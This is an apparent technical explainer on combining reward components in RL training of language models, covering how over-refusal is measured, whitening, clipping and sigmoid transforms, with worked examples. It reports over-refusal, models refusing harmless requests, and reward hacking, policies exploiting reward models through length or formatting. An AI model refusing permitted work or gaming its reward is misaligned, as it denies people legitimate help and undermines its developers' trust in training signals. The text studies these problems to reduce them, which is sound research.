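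Cai and colleagues trained with GRPO, so the safety weight of 1.0 competes with the over-refusal weight of 0.3 only in groups where both scores vary, for example when the grader wrongly flags an answer to a harmless request. The oscillation they saw suggests that such groups were fairly common, or that the model alternated between what it learned from harmful prompts and what it learned from harmless ones.

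A balance between reward components that works early in training can also fail later. In one run in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026), one component saturated early while another kept driving training, and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts.

### How do developers measure over-refusal?

Researchers usually test for over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, which includes the question about a Python process, and OR-Bench (2024) use text prompts, while MOSSBench combines images with text. Graders count how many of the prompts a model refuses. This refusal rate is meaningful only alongside a safety score, because a model that answers every request, including harmful ones, refuses none of these prompts.

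Easy prompts can understate how often a model refuses harmless requests. The model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety ratings refused 4.5% of their 198 XSTest prompts (about nine), but 15.3% of the 283 harmless prompts in the human evaluation (about 43), which included the same XSTest prompts. Different graders judged the two results, but most of the extra refusals probably came from real WildChat requests that a moderation filter had flagged. These requests are closer to the boundary of a safety policy than an XSTest question about how to kill a Python process.

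The most recent figures here, from October 2026, are Cai and colleagues' results on MOSSBench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SAFE-PRO | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before safety training | 24.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an earlier safety method | 38.4% |

In this comparison, the same 7-billion-parameter model refused between 19.7% and 38.4% of harmless requests, depending on the safety training method. The commercial models date from 2024, so the results don't describe current frontier models.

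Counting refusals also becomes less informative as models learn to give partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives instead of only refusing. A vague answer to a harmless question isn't counted as a refusal, but it may still be useless. Rating the helpfulness of safe responses, as Yuan and colleagues do, can detect such answers.

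### Is the reward balance to blame, or the training data?

In the clearest case of data causing over-refusal, Mu and colleagues' first model trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. They traced this to the reward model's training data, where only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the low-ranked responses. The data therefore contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and the reward model learned to score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers.

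The safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data. Mu and colleagues corrected the data by adding a refusal to the low-ranked responses for every harmless prompt. The retrained model answered most harmless requests, although it still refused more of them than the model trained with rules. Correcting the data had a much larger effect than multiplying the hand-set weights by ten.

Reward balance still matters, because the faulty data harmed the model through the reward. It shrank g, the gap in the earlier formula between the scores of an answer and a refusal, so even a small safety penalty could make refusing worthwhile. Another component can widen the gap again. When Mu and colleagues added their rules to the corrected reward model, the share of harmless requests their smaller model answered rose from 75.3% to 91.7%.

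The mix of prompts during reinforcement learning also affects the balance. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts that the model should refuse to prompts that it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. This ratio should matter even more with GRPO, because dividing by each group's spread gives a harmless prompt as much weight as a harmful one, whatever the size of the penalty.

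Cai and colleagues compared the two causes experimentally. Training only on the original single-turn data, without their new dialogues, raised the refusal rate to 30.9%, nearly as much as removing the over-refusal penalty did. However, the dialogues also taught the model to ask questions, which it can do instead of refusing.

Developers can check for both causes before training. They can use the full reward to score a helpful answer and a polite refusal to each of a few hundred harmless prompts. The difference between the scores is the gap g, and the fraction of helpful answers that the safety grader flags is f. If the penalty is close to g/f for any kind of prompt, the policy has an incentive to refuse prompts of that kind. A small gap suggests a problem with the reward model's data, and a high flag rate suggests a problem with the grader.

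## What does whitening fix?

Whitening puts reward components with different units on a common scale. For each component, the training code subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, both computed over a reference set or a running batch. A reward model that scores from −30 to 30 and a verifier that scores 0 or 1 then both have a standard deviation of 1 over that data. Whitening doesn't guarantee equal standard deviations within a single group of responses, where GRPO makes its comparisons.

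### Three operations with similar names

People use "reward normalization" for three different operations, and only one of them changes the balance between components.

Per-component whitening rescales each component before the code adds them:

R = w₁(r₁ − m₁)/s₁ + … + wₙ(rₙ − mₙ)/sₙ

Here mₖ and sₖ are component k's mean and standard deviation over the reference set. The means are constants, so they cancel out of the advantage, and component k's coefficient becomes wₖ/sₖ. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same weights for components that the code normalizes with batch statistics. Whitening is therefore a rule for choosing coefficients, and it gives a reward model with a standard deviation of 10 a tenth of its nominal weight.

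Reward scaling adds the components first, then divides the total by a running standard deviation. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) does this for its PPO agents after subtracting a running mean, using settings from a public collection of PPO configurations. This divides every component by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. Scaling still helps PPO by keeping the value network's targets at a manageable size.

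Advantage normalization comes last. It subtracts the batch mean from every advantage and divides by the batch standard deviation, so everything is again divided by the same number. In GRPO this changes very little, because every group with varied rewards already has advantages with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If rewards are tied within 30% of groups, the batch's standard deviation is √0.7, or 0.84, and all the advantages grow by about 20%.

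*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives a common reason for standardizing a single learned reward. Adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but can change the variance of the gradients and so make training unstable. This is a good reason to standardize, but it is unrelated to balancing reward components.

### The four responses after whitening

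In the four-response group from the second section, the verifier gives 1, 1, 0, 0 and the reward model gives 1, −1, 4, 2. Suppose the reward model's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 over a reference set. Its whitened scores are then 0.5, −0.5, 2 and 1. Adding the verifier's scores gives 1.5, 0.5, 2 and 1, and subtracting the mean of 1.25 gives 0.25, −0.75, 0.75 and −0.25. Response 3, a wrong answer, still comes first, and response 2, a correct one, still comes last.

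The table shows the GRPO advantages under each operation:

| Operation | Response 1 (correct) | Response 2 (correct) | Response 3 (wrong) | Response 4 (wrong) | Reward model's spread ÷ verifier's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Divide the total by any running standard deviation | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Normalize advantages over a batch with 30% tied groups | 0 | −1.69 | 1.69 | 0 | 3.6 |
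| Whiten the reward model only | 0.45 | −1.34 | 1.34 | −0.45 | 1.8 |
| Whiten both, with a reference pass rate of 50% | 1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −1.34 | 0.9 |

Whitening divides the reward model's scores by 2, their standard deviation over the whole reference set. This halves the reward model's influence relative to the verifier, but the reward model still has more influence in this group, where its whitened scores have a spread of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for the verifier.

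Whitening the verifier as well moves a correct answer into first place, but response 3 still beats response 2. Response 3's whitened reward-model score is 2.5 higher, so response 2 can rank above it only if passing the verifier adds more than 2.5. After whitening, a pass scores 1/√(p(1 − p)) more than a fail, where p is the reference pass rate. This difference exceeds 2.5 only when p is below 20% or above 80%. Whether training favours both correct answers to this question therefore depends on how hard the other questions in the reference set are.

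Differences between prompts cause a similar mismatch, because they add to the reference standard deviation but not to the spread within a group. If three quarters of a reward model's variance lies between prompts, its typical spread within a group is √0.25 = 0.5 after whitening.

Putting reward models on a common scale doesn't equalize their variance within prompts. Razin and colleagues show this with five reward models that differed only in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own responses. The model trained entirely on such pairs had about twice the within-prompt variance of the model trained on none. Retraining a reward model on fresh responses can therefore change its influence even if its overall scale stays fixed.

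A compromise is to keep a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt, as *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does for image generators. This removes the differences between prompts and uses more scores than a single group contains. But every prompt has to appear repeatedly in training, and some of the stored scores come from older versions of the policy.

### From one reward model to Llama 2

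The early language-model papers whitened a single reward, mostly to keep it in proportion to the KL penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and normalized the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's responses. In the runs that gathered human labels during training, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random final layer. Without a fixed reward scale, the same KL coefficient could have given the penalty a different weight relative to the reward after each retraining.

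Their code could also whiten rewards in each minibatch. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces the function, which, when applied to rewards, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the mean back. Rewards of 0, 1 and 5 become 1.07, 1.54 and 3.39, so the gaps shrink while the average stays at 2.

*Llama 2* (2023) applied whitening to a reward built from two models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Both returned scores between 0 and 1, and Meta's developers combined them in three steps:

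1. If the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score.
2. The code converted the chosen score with the logit function, ln(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the squeezing of scores into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9.
3. The code whitened the result and subtracted the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

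On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, and 55% of all unsafe responses scored below it.

The developers wanted whitening to improve stability and to balance the reward against the KL penalty. It did nothing to balance safety against helpfulness, because the code had already picked one of the two scores for each response. The selection rule set that balance, and it could favor an unsafe response over a safe one. On an untagged prompt, for example, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 gets −1.82 after the logit, while a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.10 gets −2.20. Whitening can't fix this because it preserves the order of the scores.

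### PopArt: separate statistics for each task

Researchers working on Atari agents had already run into the problem of one reward outweighing others. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, while a Pong reward is never larger than 1. Earlier agents clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which also changed what they were learning to do. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) proposed an alternative called Pop-Art, which normalizes the value network's targets using a running mean μ and standard deviation σ.

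The network predicts a normalized value n, and the code recovers the real value as σn + μ. Updating μ and σ would change every prediction, including the accurate ones, so Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer to cancel the change. For example, if n is 1.5, μ is 10 and σ is 4, the predicted value is 16. If new data move μ to 12 and σ to 8, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer so that n becomes 0.5, and the prediction stays at 8 × 0.5 + 12 = 16.

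Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, used this to train one agent on 57 Atari games. Each game had its own μ and σ, and the code used them to rescale the policy's updates as well as the value network's. They compared it with the same agent without PopArt. The scores below are medians over the games, with 0% for random play and 100% for a human player:

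| Rewards | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Unclipped | 0.3% | 107.0% |

The gain with clipped rewards shows that putting every reward in the same range isn't enough. Frequent small rewards add up to larger totals than rare ones, and totals also grow as the agent gets better at a game. Hessel and colleagues point out that one shared pair of statistics would not be enough for many tasks.

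PopArt balances rewards across tasks rather than across components of one response's reward, since each Atari game has its own reward and its own episodes. The closest case for language models is a PPO run that scores some prompts with a verifier and others with a reward model. Normalizing with separate statistics for each kind of prompt would stop the reward model's larger numbers from dominating. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Atari researchers later moved mostly from PopArt to squashing the targets with a nonlinear function.

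### What do current libraries and recent reports do?

Current libraries mostly normalize the total reward. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents a widely used open-source trainer that, by default, adds the weighted rewards and then divides the sum by the group's standard deviation. Developers can instead divide the sum by the batch's standard deviation or leave it unscaled. A separate setting normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. None of these settings whitens components against a reference set, so developers who want that must do it in their own reward functions.

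verl, an open-source training library with code from ByteDance, whitens PPO advantages over the whole batch. Its GRPO function works on one summed score per response, and developers who want separate normalization have to choose a different function and list the components by name.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues document similar choices for the AReaL library in *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*. AReaL has separate settings for normalizing rewards and advantages, but each response carries only one reward number, so neither setting can rebalance components. By default, AReaL divides advantages by the batch's standard deviation, even in its GRPO configuration, although the GRPO formula on the same page uses the group's standard deviation. Readers therefore can't tell which statistics a run used from the algorithm's name alone.

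*PerturbCellRL* (2026), a paper on models that predict how cells respond to perturbations, standardizes only the reward component that lacks a natural scale, a score for the whole population of cells. It leaves two penalties for implausible single cells on their original scale from 0 to 1, then standardizes the total. This seems sensible when a score of 0.5 has a fixed meaning that the developers want to keep, since whitening would discard that meaning.

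### Where the mean and standard deviation mislead

#### The policy changes

Statistics from a fixed reference set go out of date as the policy improves. Suppose the reference pass rate is 10%, so whitening makes a pass score 3.3 higher than a fail. When the policy reaches a 50% pass rate, the whitened verifier's overall standard deviation is 1.67 instead of 1. At 90% it returns to 1, so the verifier's influence rises and then falls even though its coefficient stays the same.

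Running statistics follow the policy but mix its past with its present. *DCPO* (2025) gives formulas for accumulating them over training. After i iterations with the same number of responses, the accumulated variance is

σ² = [σ_new² + (i − 1)σ_old² + ((i − 1)/i)(μ_old − μ_new)²] / i

where "new" refers to the latest iteration and "old" to all the earlier ones together. The last term grows when the average score moves. Suppose a component had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over nine iterations, and in the tenth its mean jumps to 5 with the same standard deviation. The accumulated standard deviation becomes 1.3, which is 2.6 times the spread before or after the jump. Whitening then gives the component less than half its intended influence because the policy got better at it.

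Using only recent scores reduces this problem but makes the estimates noisier. Pop-Art uses recent statistics, while *Return-based Scaling* (2021) proposes a related method that uses statistics from the whole run. In one of that paper's Atari comparisons, Pop-Art did almost as well as the proposed method overall but had a much lower median score. The two methods rescale different quantities, so the result doesn't show which kind of statistics is better.

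#### A few extreme scores

One extreme score can shrink the whitened spread of all the others. If 999 scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, adding a score of 100 raises the standard deviation to 3.3, so whitening reduces the standard deviation of the original 999 to 0.3.

van Hasselt and colleagues worried about the opposite danger, that a huge target would arrive before the statistics had adapted and cause a damaging update. They update the statistics first, giving the new target a weight β, and prove that no normalized target can then exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size. The limit is 100 for a β of 0.0001 and about 10 for 0.01. But a larger β also lets the extreme score inflate the standard deviation more, and at 0.01 half of its weight remains after 69 further updates.

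#### Scores with two peaks

A mean and a standard deviation describe a bell curve well, but not scores that form two clusters. Suppose half of a reward model's scores lie around −5 and half around 5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster and 5.1 overall. After whitening, a group whose responses all fall in one cluster has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the whitened reward barely separates good responses from very good ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues left open whether the mean and variance are always the best choice, and considered normalizing by percentiles.

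A component with only two values is the extreme case. Whitening sets the gap between them at 1/√(f(1 − f)), where f is the share of scores at the rarer value, whatever gap the designers chose:

| Share of responses at the rarer value | Gap after whitening |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 5% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 32 |

Whitening makes safety penalties of 2.5 and 25 identical if the grader flags the same responses. If it flags 1% of all responses, each flag lowers the whitened reward by about 10. On alarming-sounding questions where it flags 30% of answers, answering lowers the reward by 3 on average, while the whitened helpfulness score has a standard deviation of 1. Whitening the penalty can therefore encourage over-refusal even if the designers set a small one.

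#### Components that hardly vary

Whitening scales up a component as it saturates, even though the component is becoming less useful. For a format check worth 1 point, the whitened gap between passing and failing is 10 when 99% of responses pass and 32 when 99.9% do. PPO would apply this full penalty to a rare failure. GRPO limits the size of the advantage by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but one badly formatted response would still outweigh differences in correctness within its group.

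The same happens when a reward model gives almost identical scores to everything. If its scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, whitening multiplies them, and any noise in them, by 100. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, such as the 0.00001 that AReaL uses by default, but this only prevents division by zero. A floor of 0.1 on the standard deviation would keep the whitened spread at 0.1 in this example. Developers have to choose a floor for each component, which brings back some of the manual tuning that whitening was meant to avoid.

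### Removing the correlations too

In statistics, whitening often means removing the correlations between variables as well as rescaling each one. Bai and colleagues apply it to reward components after normalizing them, so that two components that reward nearly the same thing don't count it twice. They estimate the correlations separately for each kind of task, using a running average because the correlations shift as the policy learns. In their runs, this left the components less correlated than GDPO did.

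However, full whitening can give a component with a positive nominal weight a negative effective weight, according to *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. The policy is then rewarded for lowering that component's score when the others stay fixed.

A case with two components shows how. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.8 and nominal weights of 1 and 0.3. Full whitening multiplies the weights by the inverse square root of the correlation matrix:

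- The first component's weight becomes 1.49 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 1.27.
- The second component's weight becomes 1.49 × 0.3 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.30.

At this correlation, full whitening makes the second weight negative whenever its nominal value is less than half that of the first. Rescaling each component separately never changes a weight's sign, because it only divides weights by positive numbers. Developers who use full whitening should check the signs of the resulting weights.

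### Calibrating rewards to demonstrations

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, combine whitening with a different target. Instead of asking for the highest score, they ask for a score close to that of a human-written example:

r_calibrated = −(r(response) − r(demonstration))²

To combine several components, they calibrate and whiten each one, then add them without coefficients. Whitening matters because the squared gaps have very different sizes. A summary that is 20 tokens too long loses 400 points, while one whose reward-model score is off by 1 loses 1 point.

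They tested this on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO, a reward model and a length penalty. The alternative was to add the length penalty with a coefficient, which they tuned to 0.005 to match the demonstrations. A 70-billion-parameter model judged the summaries, and the last column adds up how far its ratings were from those for the demonstrations:

| Summaries | Reward-model score | Length in tokens | Difference from demonstrations |
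|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40.2 | – |
| Model before training | 0.45 | 115 | 1.11 |
| Tuned coefficient | 4.68 | 50.2 | 0.30 |
| Calibrated rewards | 4.23 | 39.4 | 0.30 |

Calibration matched the tuned version in the judge's ratings and came closer to the demonstrations in both length and reward-model score, without a search for the coefficient. The comparison covered one task with two components, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with five or six.

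Calibration also changes which responses score highest. Suppose the four-response question has a correct demonstration with a reward-model score of 2. The calibrated reward-model scores are −1, −9, −4 and 0, and the calibrated verifier scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1. For simplicity, we compute the whitening statistics from these four responses, which gives sums of 1.71, −0.57, −1.14 and 0. Response 3 falls from first to last because calibration penalizes its reward-model score of 4 for exceeding the demonstration's. Response 4, which is also wrong, still ranks above the correct response 2 because its reward-model score matches the demonstration's.

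The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it penalizes a response for being better than the demonstration as much as for being worse. Rita and colleagues also warn that it reproduces biases in the demonstrations. The method suits goals with a natural target, such as summary length, better than goals where developers want the policy to do better than the demonstrations.

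## What do clipping, squashing and ranking do to a dominant component?

Clipping, squashing and ranking all limit how far apart a component's scores can lie. Clipping cuts scores off at set limits, squashing passes them through a smooth curve that flattens at the extremes, and ranking replaces them with their order. All three shrink large gaps relative to small ones, whereas whitening divides every gap by the same number, so an outlying score stays far from the rest.

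Clipping, squashing and ranking rebalance components only if the training code applies them before adding the components together. After the addition, the dominant component has already determined the order of the responses. In the four-response group the totals are 2, 0, 4 and 2, and ranking them still puts a wrong answer first and a correct one last.

### The four responses, transformed

The verifier gives the four responses 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the reward model gives them 1, −1, 4 and 2. Suppose the code leaves the verifier alone and transforms each reward-model score r in one of three ways:

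- Clipping to the range from −1 to 1: max(−1, min(1, r))
- Squashing with a sigmoid: 1/(1 + e^(−r))
- Ranking: (rank − 1)/(G − 1), where the lowest score in the group has rank 1 and G is the group size

The table shows each response's total minus the group mean:

| Transform | Reward model's new scores | Response 1 (correct) | Response 2 (correct) | Response 3 (wrong) | Response 4 (wrong) | Reward model's spread ÷ verifier's |
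|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, −1, 4, 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Clip | 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Sigmoid | 0.73, 0.27, 0.98, 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.33 | 0.5 |
| Rank | 0.33, 0, 1, 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.7 |

Response 1 comes first under all three methods, but the place of response 2, which is correct but has the lowest reward-model score, varies. Passing the verifier gives it a lead of 1 over any wrong answer, so it can fall behind one only if the transformed reward-model scores differ by more than 1. Clipped scores can differ by 2, and response 2 still comes last. Sigmoid scores always differ by less than 1, so a correct answer beats a wrong one no matter how much higher the wrong one's reward-model score is. Ranks differ by exactly 1 between the top and bottom of the group, which leaves response 2 tied with response 3.

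The width of the range therefore matters more than the choice of method. Clipping to between −0.5 and 0.5 would also produce a tie, and with the original limits, a verifier coefficient above 2 would put every correct answer ahead of every incorrect one. No fixed coefficient can guarantee this with raw scores, because a reward model's scores have no upper limit.

The guarantee covers only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. In the earlier group of four wrong answers with nearly identical reward-model scores, GRPO's advantages were 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Clipping or a sigmoid changes these by less than 0.01, because GRPO divides by the spread that remains. Ranking changes them to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Limiting a component's range doesn't stop it from determining the whole update when no other component varies.

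### Clipping: a ceiling set by hand

Reward clipping became standard practice with DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games from the screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), every positive reward became 1 during training, every negative reward became −1, and 0 stayed 0. This let the developers use one learning rate for seven games with very different scoring, but they acknowledged that the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one.

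An agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often, which isn't the same as collecting a high total, as van Hasselt and colleagues pointed out. After clipping, the 1,600-point ghost in Ms. Pac-Man counts for no more than the smallest score in the game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers clipping acceptable in many Atari experiments, but warns that it can hide important trade-offs in healthcare or drone control.

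Clipping gives every score beyond the limit the same value. In the four-response group, the clipped reward model gives 1 to responses 1, 3 and 4, whose original scores were 1, 4 and 2, so it only distinguishes response 2 from the others. As the policy improves and more of its responses pass the limit, the component's spread falls towards zero. The developers have caused this saturation by clipping, and they may want it if scores above the limit mean little.

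Clipping a safety penalty can stop the policy from learning that a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful one. In the earlier group of eight, with one bare refusal and one answer flagged at −25, the refusal got a positive advantage. If the code clips the penalty to 1, the flagged answer scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the refusal. The refusal's advantage falls to −1.73, which removes the incentive to refuse, but the flagged answer's advantage is also −1.73.

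#### Where is zero?

Fixed limits also require scores with a meaningful zero, and reward-model scores don't have one. If all four reward-model scores were 10 higher, every clipped score would become 1, and the reward model would no longer affect the update. A sigmoid fails in the same way because it would map all four scores to within about 0.0001 of 1, while ranks would stay the same.

Prompts can have different offsets, so the component's effect would vanish on prompts with a very high or very low offset. It would work as intended only on prompts in between. The usual remedy is to subtract a reference score for the same prompt before applying the transformation.

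### A sigmoid around a reference

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use a sigmoid with such a reference:

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the reward model's score for a response that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. The result can be read as the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the new response to the reference. The curve is steepest at zero, where a new policy starts, so early improvements increase the reward the most. It flattens as the score rises into the region where Fu and colleagues found that reward hacking is more likely.

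They compared this with other transforms of one reward model's score. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one epoch, and another language model judged its answers to the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts against those of the starting model. The win rates correct for the judge's preference for long answers:

| Reward used for training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
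| Whitened with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, centred on the 85th percentile of reference scores | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |

The clipped run failed completely, and its answers grew to more than three times the starting model's length. This result may not apply to clipping with fixed limits, because the limits in this run depended on running statistics, so the ceiling probably rose as the policy found ways to score higher. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues put a fixed ceiling on the reward, and lowering it reduced the reward-model score while raising the win rate.

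These results concern a single reward under PPO, and much of the gain seems to come from the value network, whose predictions were unstable with large rewards and stable with bounded ones. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no value network, and it depended on the model. With raw rewards, Gemma2-9B collapsed to a win rate of zero, while Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with or without the sigmoid. Even where the sigmoid helped, it did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mainly let training continue for longer before the model deteriorated.

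### Log-sigmoid: good on every property

A sigmoid limits how much one component can contribute, but a high score on one property can still make up for a poor score on another when the components are summed. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes how several slightly positive scores can hide a critically low one, such as a low score for political bias in a summary of election news. In a plain sum, improving a score that is already satisfactory also adds as much reward as an equal improvement to an unacceptable one.

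Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transform from the goal that a response should be good on every property. For one property, the transform is

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

They call it the LSC transformation, for log-sigmoid-centred. The derivation has four steps:

1. Call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. A reward model trained on preferences gives this probability as sigmoid(r − r_ref).
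2. Aim for a policy that writes what the starting model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each response under this policy is proportional to its probability under the starting model times the probability that it is good.
3. Training with a KL penalty has a known ideal result. If u is the reward and the penalty's coefficient is 1, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^u.
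4. The two policies match if e^u is the probability that the response is good, so u must be the logarithm of that probability.

With several properties, the target is the probability that the response is good on all of them. If the judgments are independent, this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

u = log sigmoid(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log sigmoid(rₙ − rₙ,ref)

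The components are still added together, but each is now the logarithm of a probability. If a response is very unlikely to be good on one property, that component is a large negative number, and the others can't offset it because none of them can exceed 0.

#### What the transform changes

In a single-property example from Wang and colleagues, people would prefer response A to the reference 99% of the time and response B 99.9% of the time. The raw scores of A and B differ by 2.3, so training on them multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about ten (e^2.3 ≈ 10). With the transform, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. The reward model probably can't reliably distinguish responses this good, so the tenfold shift would mostly reflect noise.

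Their other example has two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response beats the reference 90% of the time on both. A second response beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for both responses, so training on the sum doesn't favour either. The transformed sums correspond to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45, so training on them favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

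Both results follow from the shape of the curve, which is almost a straight line well below the reference and quickly flattens above it. Moving from 3 points below the reference to the reference adds 2.36, while the next 3 points add only 0.64.

Because of that straight line, the transform has no floor. If we apply it to the four reward-model scores with a reference of 0 and add the verifier's 1 or 0 unchanged, response 2 comes last again, because its score of −1 becomes −1.31. The derivation also requires the verifier's result to be the logarithm of a probability. If a pass means a 95% chance that the answer is right and a fail means a 5% chance, the four totals are −0.36, −1.36, −3.01 and −3.12, and the two correct answers rank highest. With a verifier that is never wrong, a fail would add log 0, which is minus infinity. A practical version therefore needs a small probability for a fail,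 and the size of that probability determines how strongly the verifier counts.

#### The choice of reference

The reference now sets the balance between components, as the coefficients did before. If it is low, the policy soon exceeds it, the component saturates, and the other components drive further training. If it is very high, every response falls on the straight part of the curve and the transform does not compress the component's rewards.

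When Wang and colleagues trained for one property at a time, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the harmlessness reference. A refusal is no guide to helpfulness, so for that reference they estimated the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, fitting the estimate with 64 sampled responses per prompt. They used lower references in the combined runs. When they only picked the best of several samples, both references were the median of the starting model's scores. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They chose these references to mirror the weights that had worked best for the raw sum, and say the values are probably not optimal.

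Both parts of the transform were necessary. In a test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid gave the same results as training on raw scores, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results.

#### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

Wang and colleagues trained two small reward models on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 at several strengths of the KL penalty. The baseline was the best-performing weighted sum of the raw scores, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. A response counted as a win only if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

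The transformed sum won more often than the baseline at every distance from the starting model. Policies close to the starting model had little opportunity for reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to requiring both properties at once. Consistent with this, the two scores were closer together under the transformed sum, while the raw sum often produced responses with one high score and one low one. The transformed sum's advantage grew further from the starting model, as the raw-score policy began to exploit the reward models. In the single-property runs, for example, policies trained on raw scores relied heavily on bulleted lists and advice to consult a professional, and the transform reduced both.

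This is good evidence, although the larger reward model learned from the same preference data and may share some of the small models' errors. It also doesn't settle which curve is best. When Fu and colleagues compared curves using a single reward model, the log-sigmoid did much worse than the plain sigmoid, possibly because it has no floor. They found that bounded rewards keep the value network stable.

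#### Independent judgments

The weakest assumption in the derivation is that people's judgments of a response on one property are independent of their judgments on another. Suppose 70% of people find a response helpful and 70% find it harmless. If the judgments are independent, 49% find it both. If the same people approve of both properties, the figure is 70%, and if people who approve of one tend to disapprove of the other, it could be as low as 40%. For a second response with 95% and 50%, the product is 47.5%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 50%. The transform scores the first response higher, even though it could be the worse one.

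Two reward models that measure nearly the same thing violate the assumption more clearly, because the product counts their overlap twice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because separate reward models contain no information about how the properties interact.

The exact result also assumes a KL penalty and training that gets close to the optimum. Many GRPO runs now have no KL penalty, and GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. The transformed sum still determines how the responses in a group rank, but the resulting policy no longer matches the one in the derivation.

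### Symlog and percentile scaling

Some transforms reduce extreme values without setting a ceiling. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced a popular one in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. The function is

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

It turns 1 into 0.69, 10 into 2.4 and 1,600 into 7.4, treats negative numbers symmetrically, and leaves values near zero almost unchanged.

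DreamerV3 applies symlog to the targets its value network predicts, then applies the inverse function to return the predictions to the original scale. The agent still pursues the original rewards, so a ghost worth 1,600 points keeps its full value, unlike in DQN. Applying symlog to a reward component instead would change the goal, and might not fix the balance. The four reward-model scores would become 0.69, −0.69, 1.61 and 1.10, and wrong response 3 would still beat correct response 2 by 1.3, even after response 2 gets the verifier's point.

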